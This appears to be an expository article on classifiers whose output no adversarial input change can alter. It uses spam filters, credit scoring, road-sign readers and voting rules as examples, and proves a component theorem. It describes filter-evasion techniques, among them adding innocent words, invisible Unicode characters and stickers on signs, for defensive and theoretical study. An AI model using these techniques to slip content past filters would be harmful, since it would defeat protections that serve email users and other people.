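# Non-manipulable algorithms: when a classifier's output can be unchanged by every adversarial action, and what that costs

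## Classifiers and adversaries who change their inputs

An algorithm is non-manipulable, in the strong sense, if no change that an adversary can make to its input ever changes its output. This property matters for systems such as spam filters, credit scores, malware detectors and road-sign readers, because people who would gain from a wrong answer partly control the information these systems use. They can often get a wrong answer by altering a detail the system relies on. The main difficulty is that easily altered details are often informative, so a system that ignores them makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

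Security researchers study this problem as adversarial machine learning, and researchers interested in incentives study it as strategic classification, where the people changing their inputs are applicants for loans or college places. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argues that the two fields use essentially the same mathematics but have borrowed surprisingly little from each other.

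### Classifiers, features and clean accuracy

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate. The rule uses features, which are measured properties of the input, such as whether a certain word occurs in an email, how much money an applicant has saved, or how bright each pixel of a photograph is. Programmers can write the rule by hand, but in machine learning a training procedure adjusts the rule's numerical settings until the rule makes few mistakes on a large collection of examples with known labels.

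An older type of spam filter shows how features turn into a decision. The naive Bayes filter, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe as the most popular kind of its time, gives each message a score:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. The sum runs over the message's features, and P(feature | spam) is the share of spam that has the feature. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds log 10 to the score, and one ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts log 10. The filter flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

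A classifier's accuracy depends on the inputs it receives. The data distribution is how often each combination of features and correct label occurs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs from that distribution that the classifier labels correctly, or the probability that f(x) = y for a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) gives the example of an object recogniser trained on carefully curated photographs, which may do well on other curated photographs but badly on casual ones from mobile phones. Designers have traditionally assumed that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, but an adversary deliberately violates that assumption.

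An adversary can attack a classifier during training or after it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the first kind of attack poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training examples, their labels or the model itself. It calls the second kind evasion when the attacker alters an input to the finished model. For example, a spammer can poison a filter by getting false labels into the mail it learns from, or evade it by rewording a message to get past the finished filter. Non-manipulability defends only against evasion, since it applies when the classifier is fixed and the adversary can change only the input.

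### Manipulative actions and the manipulation graph

A manipulative action is a change that an adversary can make to an input before the algorithm processes it. The action set consists of all manipulative actions that the designer assumes the adversary can take.

A typical action for a spammer is to add innocent words to a message. Lowd and Meek trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and measured how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam did much better, and with a well-chosen list, fewer than 150 were enough against either filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30, because they could build a message that the filter only just flags, add one word at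 a time, and note which words get it through. The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on unaltered messages but was in one respect more exposed. Its most innocent word supplied 63% of what the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the best such word in the naive Bayes filter.

Ordinary customers can also change a classifier's inputs legally. In *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, Zhang and Conitzer (2021) imagine a financial institution that selects customers by the savings balance on a bank statement. Customers can look poorer by moving money to another account before the statement date, but they can't look richer. If the product is a loan secured on savings, nobody wants to look poorer, so the action does no harm. If a charity offers the product to people with low savings, every customer who wants it moves money out, and the selection becomes meaningless.

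Real borrowers behave similarly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, describe lenders in the developing world that compute credit scores from mobile phone use, and borrowers who have learned which habits raise their limit. The researchers built a phone app that imitated this scoring and ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, paying participants if the app classified them as, say, high earners. Participants found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. When participants learned the details of the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard methods fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a method that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change.

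The usual adversarial action on an image is to change many pixels slightly. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot altered a picture of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a neural network (a classifier built from layers of simple numerical units) labelled it a yield sign. Adversaries who alter physical signs have to make coarser changes. In one attack described by NIST, researchers fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

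Each action in the action set must also leave the correct answer unchanged. If somebody replaces the stop sign with a yield sign, a classifier that outputs "yield" is correct. This condition is harder to apply to people. Moving savings to another account for a week doesn't change how rich a customer is, but an exam can lead students to study, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, and then the higher score reflects a real change.

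A manipulation graph has a point for every possible input and an arrow from x to x′ wherever a manipulative action turns x into x′. Zhang and Conitzer use the arrow to mean "can pretend to be", and *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) credits them with the idea. Recent work such as *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses the same definition.

The arrows are directed, and in the savings example each one runs from a higher balance to a lower one. A connected component is a maximal set of inputs linked by arrows, regardless of direction, so all the balances form a single component even though no customer can move to a higher balance. A feature that nobody can alter splits the graph into separate components, because no arrow leads from one value of that feature to another.

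Zhang and Conitzer argue that when there are only two outputs, the graph loses nothing by leaving out how much an action costs, though the omission may seem serious after the Kenyan experiment. A person makes a change exactly when approval is worth more than the change costs, so the graph needs only the arrows worth following. This holds only while the stakes are fixed, since a larger loan would justify more effort and so add arrows. People also differ in what they can change, and a designer who infers the graph from data will get some of it wrong. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* addresses both complications. Any guarantee about a manipulation graph therefore holds only against the adversary the designer assumed.

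### A short history of evasion

Research on evading classifiers began before the work on neural networks that many people associate with it. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), it dates from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam message past a filter and leave it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words, and in 2005 they began putting the whole message inside an image. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to confuse the software. A second line of research began in December 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network output a label of their choice, and produced a set of images that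 look normal to a person but that the network labelled as ostriches. A simple digit classifier still got 51% right on handwritten digits with so much random noise that a person could hardly read them, but none right on digits with much smaller, deliberately chosen changes. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one network. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples, and mathematicians are still working out why they exist, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

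The older attack also persists. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace a weakness of current malware detectors directly to the one Lowd and Meek found, in which harmless features added to a malicious program can outweigh the evidence against it. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that the security company Barracuda found over a million phishing emails with text added to sway AI-based filters.

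### A spam filter with two features

A small example lets us count exactly what an adversary can do. Suppose a spam filter sees two yes/no features of each message: whether the sender's account is new and whether the text contains a flagged word. The sender can remove the word but cannot change the account's age. (A real spammer might hijack an old account, but the example rules this out.) The counts for 1,000 unaltered messages are as follows.

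| Sender's account | Flagged word | Spam | Legitimate | More common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Present | 300 | 20 | Spam |
| New | Absent | 60 | 80 | Legitimate |
| Old | Present | 70 | 40 | Spam |
| Old | Absent | 20 | 410 | Legitimate |

The table represents the data distribution with 1,000 messages, 450 spam and 550 legitimate. A filter that uses only these two features must give every message in a row the same label, so it is most accurate when it gives each row its more common label. That filter flags a message exactly when the word is present, regardless of the account's age. It is right on 300 + 80 + 70 + 410 = 860 messages, so the highest clean accuracy possible with these features is 86%.

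The manipulation graph has four points, one for each row, and two arrows. One arrow leads from "new, present" to "new, absent" and the other from "old, present" to "old, absent". The graph has two connected components, the new accounts and the old ones. The best rule gives different outputs at the two ends of each arrow, so every spammer whose message contains the word can get the message through by following an arrow.

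Now suppose that all the spammers drop the word and legitimate senders write as before. The filter now passes the 370 spam messages that used to contain the word, along with the 80 that never did. It still blocks the 60 legitimate messages that contain the word, so it is right only on the 490 legitimate messages that don't. Its accuracy under attack, the share of correct outputs after the adversary has altered the inputs as it chooses, is 490 out of 1,000, or 49%.

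A filter that passed every message would be right on 550, so the best rule on clean data now does worse than no filter at all. Each time a spammer removes the word from a message, the rule gets one more answer wrong, so it falls below 550 once spammers have removed the word from more than 310 of the 370 spam messages.

A spammer can hide a word from a filter while still showing it to the recipient. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a campaign, tracked by Microsoft, whose senders disguised words with invisible characters. The recipient sees "funding", but a filter looking for that string finds only fragments. The campaign sent up to 2.37 million emails a weekday, according to *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Phishers Are Hiding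 Inside Text You Can't See* (BugsToday, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences still caught more than 99% of the messages Microsoft observed, with the help of other checks, such as the sender's reputation and the links in the message, which invisible characters in the text don't change.

This suggests using rules that depend only on what the adversary cannot change. Such a rule would give the same output at both ends of every arrow, so removing the word would achieve nothing. The filter that passes everything meets this condition but is useless, so the question is whether a rule can meet it and still be useful.

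## The strong definition and the weaker ones near it

Let f be a classifier and A an action set, and write a(x) for the input that an adversary gets by applying the action a to the input x. The classifier is strongly non-manipulable for A, or invariant, if

f(a(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every action a in A.

If an action isn't possible from an input x, then a(x) = x. In the manipulation graph, the condition means that f gives the same output at both ends of every arrow.

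The closest published definition is global robustness, as defined in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023). It requires any two inputs at most a fixed distance ε apart to get the same label, so it is the special case in which A contains every change up to size ε. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness, and one version it lists is only a statistical profile of how a network behaves around a number of test inputs.

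### What each part of the definition requires

The condition covers every input, including unusual ones. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a requirement of this kind too strong to be practical, since most real networks are likely to violate it. Many researchers therefore ask only about typical inputs. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) count a classifier as robust if more than 99% of randomly drawn inputs keep their correct label under every small change. But an adversary can start from an unusual input, and can alter an input more than once. If the condition holds everywhere, then f(b(a(x))) = f(a(x)) = f(x) for any two actions a and b, so no sequence of actions changes the output. A guarantee for typical inputs may fail at the second action, because the first can produce an atypical input.

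The condition also covers every action, whether or not anyone would profit from it. In the two-feature spam filter above, suppose people can add the flagged word as well as remove it. No spammer would add it, but a rival who can slip text into a company's newsletter might do so to get the newsletter blocked. An invariant filter is safe from both, and its designer needn't guess what each adversary wants.

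"Output" can mean a label or a score. If the threshold is 0.5, an altered message whose spam score falls from 0.95 to 0.80 keeps its label, but the change matters if another program uses the score. Some researchers allow the score to move by up to a small amount δ. Izza and Marques-Silva object that this is the wrong condition for a classifier, because a small change in score can change the label, as when the score falls from 0.501 to 0.499. If the classifier makes random choices, the natural condition is that each label has the same probability before and after the action. A filter that blocks every message with probability 0.3 meets this condition. A spammer can still get a message through by sending it repeatedly, since invariance limits only what the spammer can achieve by changing the message.

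Like any guarantee about a manipulation graph, the property depends on the action set A. A classifier that is invariant for one action set is also invariant for any subset of it, but may not be if actions are added. A filter that uses only the age of the sender's account is invariant if spammers can only drop the flagged word, but not if they can also hijack old accounts. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by writing each change as a function of the input and an amount with a stated range.

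### Weaker guarantees

Several weaker guarantees are easy to confuse with invariance. In the table, v(y) is the value that the adversary places on the output y.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong non-manipulability | f(a(x)) = f(x) for every x and every a in A |
| One-sided robustness | v(f(a(x))) ≤ v(f(x)) for every x and every a in A |
| Local robustness | f(x′) = f(x) for one given x and every x′ within distance ε of it |
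| High accuracy under attack | f is still correct after the adversary's preferred change, for a large share of random inputs |
| No profitable manipulation | v(f(a(x))) − v(f(x)) is at most the cost of a, for every x and every a in A |
| Secrecy | None on f, but the adversary doesn't know f |

An applicant for the loan secured on savings gains nothing by hiding money, so the bank's rule has one-sided robustness, which economists call incentive compatibility. The rule isn't invariant, because hiding enough money turns an approval into a refusal. The bank needs a stronger guarantee only if somebody else with access to the account wants the customer refused.

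For local robustness, Izza and Marques-Silva give an example with a single feature. They trained a classifier on five numbers, with the label 0 for 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and the label 1 for 0.7 and 1. It outputs 1 from about 0.6946 upwards. At the training example 0.7, any change smaller than about 0.0054 leaves the label the same, so the classifier would pass a test of robustness to changes of that size at the training examples. But at the boundary itself, the slightest decrease changes the label. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore criticise a competition for verification tools, whose organisers check networks at randomly sampled inputs. Such checks give some information about ordinary inputs, but they can't establish a guarantee for all of them.

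A classifier with high accuracy under attack can still misclassify a few attacks, and an adversary can repeat those. Suppose a spam filter classifies 99% of messages correctly even after spammers have altered them as effectively as they can. A spammer needs only one message from the remaining 1% and can then send a million copies of it. The 99% is measured over the data distribution, and the spammer doesn't have to draw messages from that distribution.

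An action may also succeed but cost the adversary more than it gains. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes the usual model, in which people don't take such actions. If hijacking an old account costs $5 and a delivered spam message earns a cent, no spammer will hijack an account to send a single message. The filter that uses account age is then safe in practice, though not invariant. It stops being safe if one hijacked account can send a thousand messages.

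Governments and companies often rely on secrecy, which doesn't alter the classifier. The US tax authority, for example, keeps secret both the algorithm that scores tax returns for audit and the scores. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that officials and companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure, because people can seldom change the information that such algorithms use, even when they know the rule. In those cases, secrecy adds little to the protection that the small action set already gives.

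Where people can change their inputs and test the results, a secret rule may not stay secret for long. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) considers a rule that accepts an input only if certain yes/no features are all present. An adversary starts with an input that has every feature and removes one feature at a time. Each rejection identifies a feature that the rule requires, so with n features, n test inputs reveal the whole rule. Secrecy also favours insiders who know how a system works, according to *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018).

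### Accuracy with and without an adversary

If no action changes an input's correct label, an invariant classifier f is exactly as accurate under attack as on unaltered inputs. Let y be the correct label of x, and let a* be the action the adversary prefers at x, which may be to do nothing. Accuracy under attack is the probability that f(a*(x)) = y. Since f is invariant, f(a*(x)) = f(x) for every x, so this probability equals the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

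A filter that flags all new accounts, for example, correctly classifies the 360 spam messages from new accounts and the 450 legitimate ones from old accounts, or 810 of the 1,000 messages. That total does not change when every spammer drops the flagged word. The designer of an invariant classifier can therefore use ordinary data to measure its accuracy under attack, without simulating an attack.

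The converse is false, since the two accuracies can be equal even if the classifier isn't invariant. Suppose a road-sign classifier mistakes a worn speed-limit sign for a stop sign, and a sticker makes it output "yield" instead. Both answers are wrong, so the sticker changes the output but not the accuracy. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that definitions based on a changed prediction include such cases, because they apply whether or not the original prediction was right. Another sticker might turn the wrong answer into the right one. An adversary who wants errors would never use it, so it wouldn't affect accuracy under attack, but an invariant classifier's output must stay the same under that sticker too.

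### Constant classifiers and tampering detectors

Any constant classifier, such as a filter that passes every message, is invariant for every action set but useless, so accuracy has to be a separate requirement. Izza and Marques-Silva exclude constant classifiers from the start, but this isn't enough, because a classifier that is constant except on a few inputs that no action can reach or leave is still invariant and nearly as useless.

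A filter might have a third output, "rejected", for messages that show signs of tampering. Such a filter isn't invariant if it rejects a message a spammer has altered but would have given the original a different output. The alteration has still changed the output, even if rejecting the message seems like a success. To be invariant, the filter would have to reject the original too, along with every other message linked to it by arrows.

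This strictness matters when the adversary wants an input rejected. For example, someone can get a legitimate message rejected by inserting a few invisible characters. A car that rejects a defaced stop sign as unreadable is safer than one that classifies it as a yield sign, but the vandal has still changed what the car does.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, chose a definition that permits rejection. Two inputs within distance ε of each other may not get two different labels, but the classifier may reject either of them. To build such a classifier, they start with a network that gives each label i a score yᵢ, and compute an upper bound Kᵢ on how much that score can change per unit of change in the input. If label j has the highest score, they give rejection the score

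max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε].

The network outputs j only if yⱼ exceeds the rejection score, so no change of size ε could give another label a higher score than j. Suppose "stop" scores 5, "yield" scores 3, and both bounds are 1. For ε = 0.5, the rejection score is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and the network outputs "stop". For ε = 1.5, it is 6, and the network rejects the input. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues' network labeled 63% of the images correctly with this guarantee at ε = 1.58.

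Their definition is weaker than invariance even if rejections are acceptable. A band of rejected inputs separates the inputs labelled "stop" from those labelled "yield", and an adversary who can make several changes in a row can cross it. A classifier can also meet the definition by rejecting everything. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes a classifier with an adjustable threshold for answering "don't know". Stricter settings defeat more attacks but also make the classifier answer "don't know" to more ordinary inputs, until it is of little use.

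### Actions that change the right answer

So far, the adversary's actions have never changed the correct label. Now suppose a classifier decides whether students pass a course. One student deserves to fail, but after studying for a month, she deserves to pass. An invariant classifier gives her the same output before and after, so it must be wrong once. In symbols, if c(x) is the correct label of x and c(a(x)) ≠ c(x), then f(a(x)) = f(x) can't equal both c(x) and c(a(x)).

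The earlier condition that every action in A must leave the correct answer unchanged, so that c(a(x)) = c(x), excludes studying from A. But it also makes the definition of manipulation depend on c, which the designer doesn't fully know and is building the classifier to approximate. If A instead includes actions that change the correct answer, an invariant classifier must make mistakes.

The dilemma is milder for some actions, because we can know that an action preserves the correct label without knowing the label. A small sticker doesn't turn one road sign into another, whatever the sign is, and invisible characters don't make spam legitimate. The difficult actions are those that change the correct label for only some people, such as preparing for a test.

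Diochnos and colleagues found that researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. After an adversary has changed x into x′, researchers compare the new output f(x′) with one of three things:

| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

Invariance rules out prediction changes, the only one of the three definitions that doesn't depend on the correct label. All three agree if the classifier was right about x and the change to x didn't alter the correct label. Otherwise they can differ. For example, a perfect examiner fails the student before the month of study and passes the same student afterwards. The pass is correct, so it isn't a successful attack under the error-region definition, but it is under the other two.

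The definitions can also differ in the opposite direction, as a calculation by Diochnos and colleagues shows. Suppose that inputs are random lists of yes/no features, and that the correct answer is "accept" when two particular features are both present. A learning algorithm has produced a classifier that wrongly requires 20 features. The average number of features that an adversary must alter to change its output is

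20/2 + 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 10,

because a random input lacks about half of the 20. To produce an error, however, the adversary never needs more than three alterations. Adding the two features that really matter makes "accept" the correct answer, and the classifier normally goes on rejecting. Judged by its changes of output, the classifier looks very stable, but its stability is the mistake. (Image classifiers can fail in the same way, by ignoring changes that alter what a picture shows.)

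Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for these reasons. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that robustness under this definition usually can't be measured in practice, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs.

### Gaming and improvement

Researchers in strategic classification have responded to the dilemma by distinguishing gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the features the classifier uses but not the quality it is meant to measure, while improvement changes both.

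Kleinberg and Raghavan don't consider a rule that nobody's behaviour can affect a good goal, because it removes the incentive to improve along with the opportunity to game the rule. In their main example, a student divides limited effort between studying, cheating on the test and looking up homework answers, and the teacher sees only the test and homework marks. Suppose that an hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark, an hour of looking up answers adds three to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds two to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the final grade most. If the two marks count equally, an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 1.5 points to the final grade and an hour of studying adds two, so the student studies.

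Their general result is that a teacher can encourage a given use of effort unless students could get better marks by shifting that effort elsewhere. If any rule that rewards higher marks can encourage it, a weighted sum of the marks can too. This rule isn't invariant, because its output changes with students' behaviour, but it rewards the behaviour the teacher wants.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters whether a change is gaming or real improvement. Suppose that applicants are qualified if their skill is at least 60, and that each can raise a test score by up to five points. If the extra points are gaming, the employer should compare its decision with the applicant's original skill, and only a pass mark of 65 gives no errors. If the points reflect real learning, the employer should use the new skill instead, and any pass mark from 60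 to 65 gives no errors. With a pass mark of 62, for instance, an applicant who starts at 58 reaches 62 and passes, which is a mistake if the four points are gaming but correct if they are learning. An invariant rule can't use a pass mark at all in this example, because applicants just below it can move above it.

Cofone and Strandburg add that a strategic change can be beneficial even if it doesn't improve the person who makes it. A qualified person whom an inaccurate rule would reject may change a feature to get the decision they deserve. If the rule's output were invariant to such changes, it would keep rejecting them.

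The designer still has to know which actions are improvement and which are gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats this as a question about causes. A software company might favour applicants who contribute to open-source projects because contributing correlates with skill. The same correlation could arise because contributing makes people better programmers or because good programmers tend to contribute more. Applicants who respond by contributing more are improving in the first case and gaming in the second.

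Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering the causes behind the data. Checking whether a classifier uses features that cause the outcome is not enough to tell whether it encourages improvement. A classifier that uses only a symptom can still do so if changing both the cause and the symptom takes less effort than faking the symptom alone.

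*Gaming Helps!* (2020) proposes using people's responses to a decision rule to learn which features affect their outcomes. When people change a feature, the decision-maker can see whether their outcomes change too. This evidence is available only after people have begun to respond.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same after people change their features, so they don't sort the actions in advance. If 40% of applicants with one set of features succeed and 60% of those with another do, an applicant who moves from the first set to the second raises their chance of success from 40% to 60%. With a single feature, the best pass mark then lies between the best mark for people who don't respond to the classifier and the best mark for people who only game it.

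The assumption suits real skills and credentials, as they acknowledge, but it fails for pure gaming. For example, customers who move their savings to another account take on the features of poorer people without becoming poorer. The assumption rules out pure gaming altogether, rather than identifying which actions are gaming.

Other recent work models both kinds of action together. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), the classifier sees only the reported features, and the aim is to accept as many qualified people as possible while accepting few unqualified ones. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, note that people typically choose dishonest actions when these are easier than genuine effort, and that earlier work found no way to prevent this through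 classifier design alone. They study a series of tests that increase in difficulty and reward.

This research clarifies the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because a designer who wants an invariant classifier still needs evidence from outside the classifier that each action in A leaves the correct label unchanged. That evidence is easy to get for stickers and invisible characters, but for people's efforts to qualify for something, it may require a causal study.

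### Other uses of the word

In voting theory and game theory, "non-manipulable" means that an adversary can't gain by changing the output, though they may still be able to change it. A voting rule is manipulable if a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Otherwise it is strategy-proof.

Suppose nine people vote, four for Ann, four for Bob and one for Carol, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet, so Ann wins. If Carol's supporter prefers Bob to Ann, that voter gets a better result by voting for Bob, so the rule is manipulable. Nobody would want a voting rule that is invariant to changes in the ballots, since it would always elect the same candidate. A candidate whom everybody ranked first could then lose, which violates one of the properties that Grossi (2021) lists as possibly desirable in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*.

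Researchers also use weaker conditions. *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences* (2025), which studies how to divide people into groups according to their preferences, allows a false report to benefit the person who makes it in some situations. It requires only that the best possible result of lying is no better than the best possible result of telling the truth, and that the same holds for the worst possible results. *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* considers a different kind of protection, in which a successful false vote may exist but is hard to compute.

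In repeated games, "non-manipulable" describes learning algorithms, such as those that adjust a seller's prices each round. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of such algorithms jointly non-manipulable if an opponent can't earn more in the long run by adapting over time than by keeping to one fixed strategy, which may include random choices. The algorithms still react to what the opponent does.

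*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a single algorithm facing one opponent, the condition is closely connected with swap regret. Swap regret is how much more the algorithm would have earned by making the best consistent substitution in its past moves, such as playing rock wherever it had played scissors. In standard games with a finite list of moves, an algorithm is non-manipulable exactly when its average swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Some common learning algorithms don't meet this condition, and a strategic opponent can exploit them. Collina and colleagues show that with several algorithms, low swap regret for each one is not enough, because an opponent may still be able to manipulate them as a group.

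## Which classifiers are invariant

A classifier is strongly non-manipulable exactly when its output is constant on each connected component of the manipulation graph. The output may differ between components.

### The component theorem

For the first direction of the proof, suppose a classifier f gives the same output throughout each component. The two ends of any arrow lie in the same component, so f gives them the same output and is therefore invariant.

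Now suppose that f is invariant and that x and y lie in the same component. Then there is a finite chain of inputs

x = z₀, z₁, …, zₖ = y

in which an arrow joins each input to the next, in one direction or the other. Since f gives the same output at both ends of every arrow, f(z₀) = f(z₁) = … = f(zₖ), and so f(x) = f(y).

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) states this result for an adversary who can apply changes from a list, in any order and any number of times. The paper applies it to software that identifies a program's author from its source code. The proof uses only the equality of outputs, so it also holds if f outputs a score or a probability for each label.

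An invariant classifier therefore assigns one output to each component, so with k components and m labels there are mᵏ invariant classifiers. The two-feature spam filter has two components and two labels, so only four of its 16 possible rules are invariant: flag everything, flag nothing, flag only new accounts, or flag only old ones. If the graph has a single component, every invariant classifier is constant.

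Whether a classifier is invariant does not depend on the direction of the arrows. If x and y can both become z, an invariant classifier must give x and y the same output, because f(x) = f(z) and f(y) = f(z). This holds even if neither x nor y can become the other. In the savings example, customers with $5,000 and $3,000 can both show a balance of $1,000, so an invariant rule must give them the same answer, even though the poorer customer can never show $5,000. Direction does matter for one-sided robustness, which replaces the equality with an inequality.

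The same reasoning applies when one input can become either of two others. In *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, a later version of the same work, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues give the example of an abstract function that programmers can complete in two ways, for different purposes. An invariant classifier must give both completions the same output, though they remark that requiring this usually makes no sense.

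The theorem also gives a way to check whether an action set preserves correct labels. If no action changes the correct label, the correct labelling is invariant, so it must be constant on each component. If a component contains two inputs with different correct labels, then some action changes the correct label. This check assumes that each input has exactly one correct label, which may fail if the input is only a summary of the real object. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that ransomware and a file-compression tool can have identical features.

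### Action sets that allow only constant classifiers

If a sender can delete any word from a message, they can reduce any message to a blank one. All messages therefore belong to one component, and an invariant filter must give them all the same output. This holds even though no spammer would send a blank message.

The input that all others can be turned into need not be empty. If malware authors can add any function call to a program, they can give every program the features of one that makes every call. If vandals can paint over any part of a road sign, they can turn every sign plain black. In each case, only a constant classifier is invariant.

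A message of 200 words usually means the same with one word missing, so a designer might allow the deletion of any one word from any message. Repeated deletions then lead to the blank message, even if the designer has excluded deleting a whole message at once because that changes its meaning. Somewhere along the way, a deletion must change the correct label or produce a message that has none, though it may be impossible to say which deletion does so. The designer can avoid the problem by assuming that spammers delete only words from a fixed list of fillers. Messages that differ in their other words then stay in separate components.

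Small changes to images lead to the same result by a different route. Suppose the adversary can change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The adversary can then turn any image into any other of the same size in at most 32 steps, by moving every pixel up to 8 levels towards its target at each step. More generally, if two inputs are a distance d apart and every point on the straight line between them is a possible input, about d/ε steps of size ε join them, however small ε is.

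If the images at the two ends of the chain have different outputs, then two neighbouring images somewhere along it must also have different outputs, and an adversary who starts from either of those two can change the output in one step. For example, the one-feature classifier described earlier outputs 1 from about 0.6946 upwards. With steps of 0.1, a chain from 0.4 to 0.7 passes through 0.5 and 0.6, and the output changes at the last step, from 0.6 to 0.7.

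Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that trying to certify a classifier as robust at every point is futile. Leino and colleagues observe the same of points near the boundary between two labels, so they let a classifier reject inputs.

The argument works only if every point is a possible input, which Izza and Marques-Silva assume for most of their paper. If the possible inputs formed clusters more than ε apart, no chain could cross the gaps, and an invariant classifier could give each cluster its own label. Photographs of stop signs and yield signs may well form such clusters. But an attacker who can submit any image file can choose one that lies in a gap, so designers can rely on the gaps only if they control how images reach the classifier.

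### Constructing an invariant classifier

When the graph has several components, the simplest invariant classifier uses only features that no action can alter. Let u(x) be the list of those features, and let f(x) = g(u(x)) for any rule g. Since u(a(x)) = u(x) for every action a, the output never changes. A spam filter that uses only the age of the sender's account has this form. The designer can use any training method to find g, because f is invariant regardless of how accurate g is.

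Restricting a rule to unalterable features can discard too much, because a combination of features may be fixed even if each feature is not. Suppose that customers can move money between two accounts at the same bank, but nowhere else. They can alter either balance, so the restricted rule could use neither. But the total stays the same, so a rule based on the total is invariant.

Many other actions leave some quantity unchanged. If an adversary can reorder the words of a message but not replace them, the number of times each word occurs stays the same. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) explains that these counts discard only the order of the sequence. If the adversary can multiply a list of numbers by any positive factor, the fixed quantity is the list divided by its length, an example from *Non-Identifiability in Network Autoregressions* (2020). The list (3,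 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling it gives (6, 8), which has length 10 and also becomes (0.6, 0.8).

A formula for such a quantity is often hard to find. The designer can instead convert each input to a canonical form, one standard representative of its component, and classify that. If N(x) is the canonical form of x, then N(a(x)) = N(x) for every adversarial action a, so f(N(a(x))) = f(N(x)) for any classifier f. A filter that strips invisible characters from a message before classifying it applies this method to one kind of action. Security engineers have used the idea since the early 2000s, when they began to rewrite incoming network traffic into an unambiguous form before a monitoring program inspected it.

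Wang and colleagues' version, called normalize-and-predict, converts both the training examples and the later inputs. They tested it on 1,632 C++ programs by 204 programmers, who had all solved the same eight problems in a coding competition. The attacker changes a program's style but not what it does, for instance by turning a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop. The normaliser makes such changes in one direction only, turning every "for" loop into a "while" loop, replacing older C printing commands with C++ ones, and removing functions the program never uses.

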